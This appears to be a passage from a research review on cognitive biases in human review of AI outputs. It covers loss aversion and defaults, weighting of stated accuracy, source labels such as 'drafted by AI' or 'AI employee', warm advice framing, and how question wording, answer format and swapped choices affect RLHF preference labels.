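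If passing a faulty output and rejecting a sound one do equal harm, a reviewer with λ = 2 would pass outputs with up to a 67% chance of a fault under the first system, but only up to 33% under the second. An output with a 40% or 60% chance of a fault would therefore pass under the first system and be rejected under the second. Both thresholds fall when passing a faulty output does more harm than rejecting a sound one. If it does four times as much harm, the thresholds are 33% and 11%, compared with 20% for an unbiased reviewer.

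Real organisations rarely punish wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a malpractice case, and that nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved outside. Similarly, an organisation may never learn that a rejected output was sound. If reviewers feel extra blame only for approving a faulty output against the default, the threshold stays at 50% under "approve unless flagged" and falls to 33% under "reject unless cleared". Changing the default to rejection would then make reviewers more cautious, but they would also reject many sound outputs.

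A default can affect verdicts for other reasons. Leaving it in place may save a click or a written explanation. The default may also be informative, as wording can be, because a firm that approves outputs automatically presumably expects most of them to be sound.

Outputs with clear faults help to show whether reviewers approve because of loss aversion or to avoid effort. Loss aversion shouldn't stop reviewers from flagging an output they know is faulty, because they run no risk of being wrong. The effort of flagging might stop them if they think the fault isn't worth the trouble. In a variant of the model with a fixed penalty for every deviation, people can follow a recommendation they know is wrong.

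The model also assumes that the default becomes the reference point. A reviewer with a daily quota may instead use the number of outputs they expect to finish, and one who has just let a serious fault through may use a spotless record. If the screen has no default and requires a click for either verdict, the AI's own recommendation is a more likely reference point. The best support for the model comes from a study of real bail decisions by Albright (2023), cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, which isolated the effect of algorithmic recommendations and found that they changed how judges weighed risks. However, the study doesn't show that loss aversion was the cause, because judges may also reasonably fear public criticism.

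### How people weight a stated accuracy

Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) used hypothetical choices involving money to test prospect theory in a setting closer to AI. In Experiment 1, the choices of 91 participants followed the pattern the theory predicts on most items. The researchers also compared ten matched pairs of items that differed in whether they referred to correct or incorrect results. The wording shifted choices in four of the pairs.

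Wording made a clear difference in four of the ten pairs, which is more than chance would usually produce. If the researchers tested each pair at the 5% level and wording never mattered, they would expect about one false positive in every twenty pairs. But wording made no clear difference in the other six pairs, so rewording an accuracy figure may not change a given decision.

Experiment 2 estimated how 20 participants weighted an AI's stated accuracy and found γ = 0.751. The table compares this with Rieger and colleagues' 2017 estimate of 0.71 for people in the United States and Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 0.61 for gains.

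| γ | Weight of 5% | Weight of 50% | Weight of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no distortion) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.751 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

A system with a stated accuracy of 95% would influence choices as if it were right about 88% of the time, and one with a stated accuracy of 5% as if it were right about 10% of the time. These percentages are decision weights rather than beliefs, so participants might remember the 95% figure correctly and still give it too little weight. With only 20 participants, the estimate of 0.751 is imprecise, and the true value could easily be closer to one of the other estimates.

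Probability weighting by itself predicts almost no difference between stating an accuracy rate and stating the equivalent error rate. A 95% accuracy has a weight of 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for the chance of an error, while a 5% error rate has a weight of about 0.10. This prediction agrees with the results of Vicente and Matute's diagnosis task, where there was no significant difference between the two wordings. The shifts in Experiment 1 probably need another explanation, such as a change of reference point.

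Improvements in accuracy close to 100% add more to the decision weight than equal improvements in the middle of the scale. At γ = 0.751, raising accuracy from 95% to 99% adds 0.08 to the weight, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 60%. This could be a reasonable reaction to a tool that makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the formula would give the same result however serious the mistakes were.

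In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for probability weighting by changing the numbers people saw. They started with calibrated forecasts, in which events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time. If people treat 90% as though it were 80%, the correction displays 90% when the real chance is 80%.

In the rain experiment, 150 online workers saw 20 forecasts each, produced by a neural network from Australian weather records. They imagined planning an outdoor activity and rated how likely they were to cancel it. They then saw whether it had rained and rated how far they trusted the system. Each worker saw one of five versions of the forecasts, with 30 workers per version. The versions included the original forecasts, the calibrated forecasts, and the calibrated forecasts with the correction. A loan experiment used a similar design,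 except that participants judged each borrower before seeing the system's forecast and could then revise their decision.

Calibration alone made little difference in either experiment. Nizri and colleagues report that people's decisions followed the forecasts more closely with the correction added than with the original or merely calibrated forecasts. Trust ratings did not differ significantly among the versions whose forecasts had any value, so asking people whether they trust a system may not reveal how much they use it.

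The researchers measured the correlation between forecasts and decisions, which shows consistency rather than accuracy. The correction also pushes probabilities towards 0% and 100%, and people may find extreme numbers easier to act on even if they don't weight probabilities as the theory predicts. To check this, they gave another group equally extreme numbers but chose the outcomes at random, and this group followed the forecasts less. However, these participants could see after each forecast that it was useless, so they had good reason to ignore the forecasts. A better comparison would use another way of making useful forecasts more extreme.

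### Why a small error can count almost as much as a large one

People don't react to faults in proportion to their size. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, so going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by one unit bothers them more than going from ten units off to eleven.

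The curvature of prospect theory can be applied to accuracy by treating a perfect answer as the reference point and every error as a loss. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, writes the penalty for an error of size e as e^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, for example, an algorithm that is always off by 4 has a penalty of 2. A human expert who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has an average penalty of about 1.6. People with this penalty function would choose the expert, although the expert's average error is 5 and the algorithm's is 4.

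Dietvorst and Bharti tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that people chose between methods according to how likely each seemed to produce a near-perfect answer. When average performance was equal, people preferred the method with more variable performance. They were also less willing to use even the best possible algorithm in fields that are hard to predict, where an algorithm can beat human judgement on average yet almost never be exactly right.

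The studies in the 2025 paper examined people's own predictions. In one, 250 participants saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had and predicted the number on the next flower. The flowers averaged 3.2 spotted petals, but the most common number was 5, and 68% of participants answered within half a petal of 5. Someone who wanted to limit large errors would have answered lower. In the two studies that included a short numeracy test, people with higher scores were more likely to predict near a most common value, so confusion about numbers is unlikely to explain these predictions.

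People earned nothing for accuracy in those prediction studies. Dietvorst also ran experiments in which participants chose between predictive models with money at stake, and diminishing sensitivity still influenced their choices.

Diminishing sensitivity could lead a reviewer to reject an AI's slightly wrong cost estimate even though the alternative is a worse estimate by a person. When all the estimates are clearly wrong, it could also lead the reviewer to distinguish too little between a moderate error and a ruinous one. With α = 0.5, the step from no error to an error of 1 counts as much as the step from 1 to 4. No one has shown that this happens when people approve written reports or computer code, where errors have no obvious common scale. In some jobs, it is also correct to distinguish sharply between perfect and imperfect work. A wrong digit in an account number makes a payment fail,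 however small the numerical difference.

### Losses and the choice between a human and an AI assistant

Pay can also be framed as a gain or a loss. In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* (*Management Science*), Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) asked participants to delegate a decision task to a human or an AI assistant. Some participants earned money for good performance. Others started with a sum and lost part of it for poor performance.

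Participants who could earn money strongly preferred the human assistant, even when the AI had performed better. Participants who could lose money delegated to the two assistants at similar rates. This pattern held across tasks of differing complexity and with different amounts of money. The researchers concluded that framing a task in terms of losses can reduce algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use algorithms for decisions.

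Loss framing removed the preference for the human assistant, and participants delegated to the human and the AI at equal rates. This is not necessarily the best result, because if the AI performs better and costs the same, participants who want the most money should choose it nearly every time.

The title attributes the result to loss aversion, but the formula for loss aversion doesn't predict it. If every possible outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both assistants and leaves their order unchanged, just as it did with the doubtful report. Curvature doesn't explain much of the result either, because it makes people more willing to gamble on moderately likely losses, which should push them towards the assistant whose performance varies more. If people expect human performance to vary more, as Dietvorst and Bharti's account suggests, loss framing should have made the human more attractive.

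Bockstedt and Buckman offer a more plausible explanation, with evidence that losses increased participants' situational awareness, or attention to the circumstances of the task. Someone who pays attention to how well each assistant has performed has less reason to favour the human automatically. If that is right, loss framing might also help reviewers notice faults, but an experiment on delegation can't establish this.

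*Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in Germany that also tested whether loss aversion could reduce algorithm aversion, but found that it seemed to have the opposite effect. An employer who threatened reviewers with deductions to improve their use of AI would therefore be relying on a disputed effect, and might also make them afraid to override the AI.

### Are money gambles a good model of review?

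The main objection to applying this research is that a reviewer doesn't choose between gambles with known odds. In a typical experiment, the participant is told that there is a 50% chance of losing a certain amount. A radiologist checking an AI's finding has to judge from the scan how likely the finding is to be wrong, and can often reduce the uncertainty by looking again, which the participant can't do.

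Reviewers also learn about faults from experience, which may lead them to give rare faults too little weight, the opposite of what is predicted. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who has checked 20 of them has a 36% chance of having seen no faults. A reviewer who has seen none may act as though faults never happen, whereas someone who has only read the 5% figure may give it too much weight. An organisation that assumed γ = 0.751 for both would overestimate the weight the experienced reviewer gives to faults.

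The consequences differ too. When a reviewer approves a bad diagnosis, the patient suffers most of the harm, and the reviewer's own losses are blame, extra work or a damaged reputation. A parameter estimated from hypothetical payments may not apply to any of these. Hypothetical payments, like the diagnosis task, involve no real stakes, although real stakes wouldn't necessarily remove the biases, since Bockstedt and Buckman found a framing effect with real money.

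These objections are much stronger against the exact numbers than against the general mechanisms. A reviewer doesn't need to know the probabilities to feel that blame for a wrong override would hurt more than praise for a correct one would please. But the 60% and 40% thresholds in the first example are illustrations and aren't suitable for setting hospital policy.

A direct test would ask people to review actual AI outputs with seeded errors. Half the reviewers would earn real money for correct verdicts, while the other half would start with the full amount and lose money for mistakes. The same verdicts would have to lead to the same final pay in both groups. A separate random draw would assign each reviewer to "approve unless flagged" or "reject unless cleared", and approving an output would take as much effort as rejecting it.

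The experimenter would also need to know how likely each reviewer thought a fault was. Otherwise, if reviewers approved fewer outputs, the experimenter couldn't tell whether they had come to think faults were more likely or had started rejecting outputs at a lower probability of a fault. Asking for a probability may itself change a reviewer's decision, so the experimenter should ask only a random half of the reviewers.

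Many of the outputs in the study must be doubtful, because the formulas predict few reversals for other outputs. If each reviewer judged one output, the study would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the pass rate from 50% to 60%. Having each person judge many outputs would reduce that number, although verdicts by the same person are not independent. The study should also include some outputs with obvious faults. If the default changed verdicts on those as much as on the doubtful outputs, loss aversion would be a poor explanation, and the experimenter should look at effort or inattention instead.

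## Labels that say who produced the output

A source label, such as "drafted by AI" at the top of a report, identifies who or what produced the output under review. Framing, in the strict sense, means presenting the same fact in different ways, such as calling a tool "80% correct" or "20% wrong". Changing a label from "drafted by AI" to "drafted by a colleague" gives the reviewer different information, so a source label is not a frame in this sense, and the reviewer may have good reason to respond to it.

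Suppose 20% of an AI system's reports are faulty, compared with 5% of a colleague's. A reviewer notices an odd sentence of a kind three times as common in faulty reports as in sound ones. The chance of a fault is about 43% if the AI wrote the report and 14% if the colleague did. A reviewer who rejects any report with more than a 30% chance of a fault should reject the AI's report and pass the colleague's, even if the texts are identical.

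The label becomes less useful as the reviewer sees more of the evidence. A report that gives the wrong dose of a drug is faulty whoever wrote it. If reviewers can see everything they need to judge an output and the label still changes their verdict, that change is a bias. If they can't, the label's value depends on whether it makes their verdicts more or less accurate across the outputs they normally receive.

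An experimenter can also make the label uninformative by giving both sources the same accuracy, so that participants have no statistical reason to give one more weight than the other. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used this design in *AI adoption by human experts*. In their study, 372 Danish primary care physicians made decisions about urinary tract infections in written cases before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. Some physicians saw the signal labelled as an AI prediction, and others saw it labelled as the result of a dipstick test, which they commonly use.

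### A wrong mark from a colleague or from an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a test of source labels on 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given this mark, and others read that an AI grading system had.

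The mark of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off in either version.

| Error in the suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
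|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The adjusted differences account for the teachers' county, subject and personal characteristics. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining gap was 22% larger for harsh AI marks (the adjusted 0.30 divided by 1.38). The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. Either way, the label moved the average result by only two or three tenths of a point on a ten-point scale.

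The gap that remained under both labels was much larger than the difference the label made. After a harsh suggested mark, teachers were still off by about half of the original three points, although they could have worked out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. They may have anchored on the suggested 5, but no group graded the same exercise without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from anchoring.

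The label effect on harsh marks meets the definition of a bias, because the exercises were identical and the list contained what teachers needed. Some teachers may have thought the one wrong answer deserved a heavier penalty, but random assignment should have spread them evenly between the two labels. However, we can't tell from the experiment whether an AI label makes teachers less accurate overall, because every suggested mark was wrong. Teachers who defer more to an AI's mistakes may also be less likely to wrongly change its correct marks.

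The evidence that the label doesn't matter for lenient marks is weaker. The interval for lenient marks includes 0.30, so the label could have had the same effect there as on harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together and found that the label's effect differed significantly between them. But if the two estimates in the table are treated as independent, the difference between them has a p-value of about .15. In the registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and the public text doesn't mention harsh or lenient errors. The finding that the label's effect depends on the direction of the error therefore needs replication.

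Under both labels, teachers who had seen a lenient mark ended further from the fair mark than teachers who had seen a harsh one. The first group may have been reluctant to lower a student's mark, whoever had given it.

The effect on harsh marks was largest in groups that might seem best prepared to oversee AI. It was 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, and 0.49 among those who rated their technological skills highly. It was 0.53 among humanities teachers. The effects were small and not significant for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those with lower self-rated skills, and science and mathematics teachers.

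These comparisons don't establish that younger or more technically confident teachers are worse reviewers. Goulas and colleagues urge caution because some of the intervals overlap. The measure of technological skill was also crude. Teachers rated themselves from −5 to 5, and the median was 4, so teachers just below the median still rated themselves as very capable.

### Did teachers take harshness for competence?

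After giving their mark, teachers rated the colleague or AI on ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and said whether they understood the reasoning behind the suggested mark. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence and so left the AI's low marks mostly unchanged.

The researchers base this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect passes through each rating. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or about 73%, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares total more than 100% because the ratings overlap and they estimated each path separately.

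The ratings don't fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague after both harsh and lenient marks. The difference was smaller after harsh marks, but this seems to be because teachers thought less of a colleague who had marked too harshly than of one who had marked too leniently. Their opinion of the AI was much the same in both cases.

The mediation result is also hard to reconcile with these ratings. An indirect effect is the label's effect on the rating multiplied by the rating's relationship with the final gap. If the AI label lowers perceived ability, the product can be positive only if teachers who perceived less ability left a larger gap. Deference to a competent grader would produce the opposite relationship. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics could have changed the sign of the label's effect on the rating, but a large change would be surprising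 in a randomised experiment.

The order of the questions adds to the uncertainty, because teachers rated the source after grading. Someone who had kept most of a harsh mark might have rated the source more highly to justify that decision. Goulas and colleagues accept that the analysis is only suggestive for this reason. In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou said that teachers considered the AI less competent, fair and accountable than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh.

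Another explanation is that teachers know some colleagues are strict. They can attribute a colleague's low mark to strictness and correct it, but they may not think of software as strict. This would explain why the colleague's ratings changed with the direction of the error and the AI's did not. The label effect would then come from teachers being more willing to overrule a harsh colleague, whether or not they thought highly of the AI.

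Teachers might also expect AI graders to be generous. A low mark from a generous grader is stronger evidence of poor work than the same mark from a strict one, so giving it more weight would normally make sense. It would be a mistake in this experiment, because the list of correct answers already showed whether the work was right, but teachers may do it out of habit.

A third possibility is that teachers thought the AI had applied a rule they didn't know about, such as a deduction for poor method. If so, they should have kept its lenient marks too. The results show no sign of this, but the interval for lenient marks is too wide to rule it out.

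To separate these explanations, researchers could ask teachers how strict they expect each source to be before showing them the exercise. They could also show teachers a randomly chosen record of the source's past accuracy, as Goulas and colleagues suggest. If teachers are responding to how competent the source seems, a good record should make them keep more of the harsh marks from either source. If they are making allowance for a strict colleague, the label effect should shrink when they learn that the colleague is usually generous.

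The same team has registered a further experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), to test whether context and explanations help teachers distinguish good AI advice from bad. It will measure how often teachers follow the advice when it is accurate and when it is not, which the first experiment couldn't do.

### Calling an AI an employee

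Some companies give AI systems names and job titles and list them on the organisation chart. Researchers at Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of Boston Consulting Group, tested whether this changes how managers check an AI's work. They registered the study in January 2026 (Bedard, 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) and reported preliminary results in March (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*).

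The participants were managers in human resources (HR) and finance who regularly reviewed other people's documents. They had 20 minutes to check up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. Some read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The documents were identical under all three labels. In total, 813 managers passed the attention check.

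The three descriptions differed in more than the author's name. Managers in the tool group read that they had produced the drafts themselves with software they had recently started using. The other managers read that they were supervising someone or something that had joined their team six months earlier. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a whole description of the working relationship.

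The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of real errors that the manager found, and precision is the share of flagged passages that were errors. A manager who flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, which lowers the F1 score.

The label had no significant average effect on any main outcome. The F1 score averaged 0.48 in the tool group, and the estimated differences from that group were less than 0.01 for both the AI employee and the human employee. For the human employee, a rough 95% interval for the difference is -0.035 to 0.035, so a large average effect is unlikely. Managers found fewer than half of the seeded errors under every label, which is a bigger problem than any difference between labels.

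Wiles and colleagues looked separately at managers whose companies already listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. About 23% of the managers in their earlier survey worked at such companies. In this subgroup, the F1 score was about 0.07 (16%) lower for the AI employee than for the AI tool. With the AI employee, managers also assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents and the AI system about 8 points more.

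The subgroup result is plausible but uncertain. If these managers were as common in the experiment as in the survey, there were only about 60 of them for each label. The difference between their response and other managers' response to the "AI employee" label has a p-value of about .03, and the researchers examined several outcomes. The public registration doesn't mention the subgroup, and the full analysis plan isn't public.

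Companies were also not randomly assigned to list AI agents on their organisation charts, and those that did were larger on average and more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the manager's own use of AI did not explain the pattern, but other differences between the companies could still matter.

Managers in the subgroup also asked for an extra reviewer 22 percentage points more often when the author was labelled an AI employee. The experiment paid managers for requesting another review if they had missed more than half of the errors and charged them for it if they had not. In the subgroup, the label made managers' requests match their actual performance more often. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles interprets the extra requests as passing the work on to someone else, but some managers may have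 recognised that they had checked the documents badly, in which case asking for help was the right decision.

Summaries can easily omit the limits of the result. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that identified errors fell by 18% in a study of more than 1,200 managers, without saying that this applies to a subgroup. That figure matches the fall in recall among managers whose companies list AI agents. HCAMag, reporting on a July version of the paper, notes that the label made almost no difference for most managers.

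### Why a higher acceptance rate can mislead

The way an AI system addresses people can also affect how they respond to its advice. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) asked 462 working adults to make six comparisons of population size. After each first answer, an AI recommended the other option. Half the participants received a neutral recommendation. The rest received a warmer one that adapted the advice to their first answer. It also acknowledged their point of view and called that answer understandable, neither of which was evidence about population sizes.

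The AI always disagreed, so its advice was right exactly when the participant had been wrong. Warmth raised harmful switching (from a right answer to a wrong one) from 24.2% to 32.3% and helpful switching (from a wrong answer to a right one) from 26.3% to 39.4%. Both increases were statistically significant.

People accepted the advice clearly more often, but that alone doesn't show whether their decisions improved, which depends on how often they were right to begin with. The table applies the switching rates from the experiment to two hypothetical groups, one with harder questions than the other.

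| First answers that are right | Advice accepted, neutral | Advice accepted, warm | Final answers right, neutral | Final answers right, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 36% | 51% | 54% |
| 80% | 25% | 34% | 66% | 62% |

Acceptance rises by about ten percentage points in both groups. But warmth makes the first group slightly more accurate and the second less accurate, because people who are usually right have more correct answers to switch away from. At these switching rates, warmth lowers accuracy once people's first answers are right more than about 62% of the time. A company that measured success by accepted recommendations would judge warmth a success in both groups.

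The larger increase in helpful switching doesn't show that warmth also made people better at recognising good advice. The effects on harmful and helpful switching did not differ significantly (p = .289), and the experimenters didn't choose at random when the AI would be right. Participants whose first answers were wrong may have been less sure of them and therefore easier to persuade. A better test would make the AI right or wrong at random, whatever the participant had answered, and would sometimes have it agree with the participant.

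The warm messages were somewhat longer than the neutral ones, and each combined several features. Mizrak and colleagues found that the warm messages made people switch more often, but they can't tell whether the praise, the personal tone or the extra length was responsible. The task also differed from professional review, where people usually check a finished output and would have access to other evidence.

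### Experiments in which the source made little difference

Other experiments have found no effect of the source on what people do. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues, 2022), 494 people in the United States without medical training read about a man with an itchy, scaly rash between his toes. They decided whether he needed professional care or could treat himself. A mock symptom-checking app then gave the opposite advice, and they decided again. The app showed a picture of a physician, an icon representing AI or a neutral company logo.

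About 78% of participants followed the app's advice, and neither picture significantly changed how many did so or how much they said they trusted it. Compared with the neutral logo, the odds of following the advice were 1.12 times as high with the physician (95% interval 0.66 to 1.90) and 0.94 times as high with the AI icon (0.57 to 1.57). If 78% of people follow the neutral app, these intervals allow rates from about 66% to 87% with one of the pictures. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but either picture could still change the rate by several percentage points.

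The pictures were also a weak manipulation. Kopka and colleagues chose them because real symptom checkers use similar images, so the result is relevant to that kind of design. It is weaker evidence about the effect of telling reviewers plainly who did the work, and no evidence about the effect of long-term experience with an AI or a doctor. An earlier experiment by Pak and colleagues, which Kopka and colleagues cite, did find that people trusted and followed a medical aid more when it showed a physician.

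The case may have made participants easy to persuade. The correct answer was that the man could treat himself, but seeing a doctor would also have been reasonable, and people in a pretest had split about equally between the two. Of the 34 people who said they were completely certain of their first answer, 19 still changed it. When nearly everyone is ready to follow the advice, a friendlier picture can do little to increase acceptance.

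In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested explicit labels on 1,601 Americans who read messages about policy. Telling people that an AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive. This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because readers of a policy argument aren't responsible for finding its errors. Still, it counts against the idea that people automatically discount anything with an AI label.

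*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) compared an AI, a conventional decision-support system and a human expert in three simulated tasks. In the first task, 281 participants decided on loans after seeing a recommendation. The source did not affect how far they departed from the recommendation or how reliable they thought it was.

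Participants nevertheless said they trusted the human more. Average trust was about 85 for the human, 78 for the decision-support system and 76 for the AI. Trust in the human was also higher in the other two tasks, which involved X-ray images and a chemical plant. The human was described as an expert in the field, so it may have been reasonable to trust the human more.

When the researchers asked who should assess them if they were applying for a loan, participants reversed their preference and favored either technical system over a human, possibly because they expected software to be more impartial. Asking people whether they trust AI in general would not reveal this difference. Stated trust was a poor guide to what people did, as in Nizri and colleagues' study.

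A visible mistake had a clearer effect on the loan decisions than the source did. The half of participants who saw one obviously wrong recommendation departed from the advice about 50% further on average than those who saw only correct ones. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people forgave a human's mistake more readily than a machine's, although they had expected to.

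## Question wording and unstable preferences in grading for AI training

When wording changes an approver's verdict, the mistake affects one output. A grader's verdict helps train a reward model, which then scores responses that no person has read. Developers train an AI system to produce responses with high scores, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A small shift in how graders judge can therefore alter the behaviour of the finished system.

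### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that a grader prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that a grader will choose response A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. During training, the reward model scores both responses and receives a penalty of −log P, where P is the formula's probability for the response the grader chose. If many graders judge the same pair, the total penalty is lowest when the formula's probability for A matches the share of graders who chose A. The formula allows for graders who disagree or contradict themselves, but it treats all such variation as random.

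Framing effects are systematic. Suppose response A admits that it is unsure about one point, and response B doesn't. A is slightly better, with a true score 0.4 higher, so 60% of graders choose it when asked "Which response is better?" The project then changes the question to "Which response is worse?" If graders can't declare a tie, the two questions are equivalent, because calling B worse means preferring A. But suppose the new question makes graders look for weaknesses, and they take 0.8 off A's score for its admission. The difference they act on is now 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and only 40% favour A.

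The table compares this frame with carelessness that flips 20% of the labels at random.

| | Share of labels favouring A | Score difference the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 60% | 0.40 |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 56% | 0.24 |
| Frame that counts 0.8 against A | 40% | −0.40 |

With random flips, the majority of 25 labels favours A nearly three times in four, and the majority of 1,000 almost always does. With the frame, the majority of 25 labels still favours A about 15% of the time by luck, but the majority of 1,000 practically never does, so collecting more labels makes the wrong ranking more certain.

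The frame reverses only close comparisons. If A's true lead were 2, the frame would cut it to 1.2 and most graders would still choose A. But the reward model may generalize from the close comparisons and give lower scores to any response that expresses uncertainty.

### How wording and display change labels

Research on other decisions offers some evidence that asking graders which response is better may produce different judgments than asking which is worse. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) cites work in which people compared two holiday destinations, one of which had both more positive and more negative features than the other. People tended to pick that destination both when asked which they preferred and when asked which to cancel. The paper suggests that asking graders only for the better response may produce reward models that are less sensitive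 to harmful content. Its evidence comes from the scores that trained reward models give to words, so the effect on graders remains a hypothesis.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) varied the question they asked participants, who compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. Participants learned these rules first, so the researchers knew what participants were supposed to value.

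Even when graders know the rules, "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous. Suppose the vehicle starts six squares from the goal. One route moves three squares away from the goal and collects two coins, for a score of −1. The other moves three squares towards the goal, for a score of −3. The first route has the better score so far, but the second is the better decision because the best possible final total after it is 44 points, compared with 40 after the first. If graders choose the second route for this reason and the training algorithm treats their choice as a comparison of points so far, it will learn the wrong value for those squares.

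Nine people answered each version of the question. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards counting points so far (p < .05). "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards judging decisions. In a follow-up with ten people per version and tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, neither new wording significantly shifted choices in the intended direction, and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" instead shifted them significantly towards judging the quality of decisions.

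These results are weak evidence about wording. The statistical test compared individual choices, and each person made many, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The questions also differ in content, so they aren't frames in the strict sense. The results do show that a developer can't assume a reworded question will have the intended effect.

Changing the display had a clearer effect. In another experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 39 people saw each route's points so far, 43 saw how far each route's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, and 42 saw neither figure. Nobody told participants to use the figures, but their choices moved significantly towards whichever one they saw (p < .01 for both). A developer could not use this display in practice, because calculating the figures requires the values that the labels are supposed to reveal.

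The answer format matters too. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had graders either rate each AI response alone from 1 to 7 or compare two responses and choose one or call them equal. They collected both kinds of labels for the same responses, then checked whether the higher-rated response was also the one graders chose. The two formats gave conflicting results in 58% of 500 human comparisons.

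That figure overstates the inconsistency, because a pair counted as a disagreement if both responses received a 6 and a grader then preferred one of them. Ties in the ratings were probably common, since about 80% of ratings were above 4 and people often gave a perfect 7. Still, the figure isn't much lower than the 67% disagreement expected if both formats produced random answers among the three possible results. Bansal and colleagues also found cases where graders rated the more detailed response higher but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison.

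The format also affected which AI system looked best. The researchers selected responses from one system using two reward models, one trained on comparisons and the other on ratings. When people compared the selected responses with a reference response, those chosen by the comparison-trained model improved on the original system by 11.2 percentage points, and those chosen by the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated responses instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate how much the system has improved.

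### Secretly swapped choices

If graders have firm preferences, they should notice when someone attributes the opposite choice to them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's own choice has been replaced. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

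Wu recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of AI responses. Each person made 20 choices and explained ten of them on a separate page, which showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one." In four of the ten cases, the page showed the response the person had rejected. The response had no label such as "A" or "B", and participants could not look back at the pair.

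Participants explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Most participants did not defend the rejected response so clearly. Wu used language models to sort the explanations by which response each one described, and checked the results.

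| What the explanation contained | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Content from the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Content from the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

Excluding objections, 111 explanations referred to a particular response, and 62% of these referred to the one the participant had originally chosen. The participants who gave those explanations remembered something about their choice, even if they missed the swap or decided not to mention it. Nine people who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

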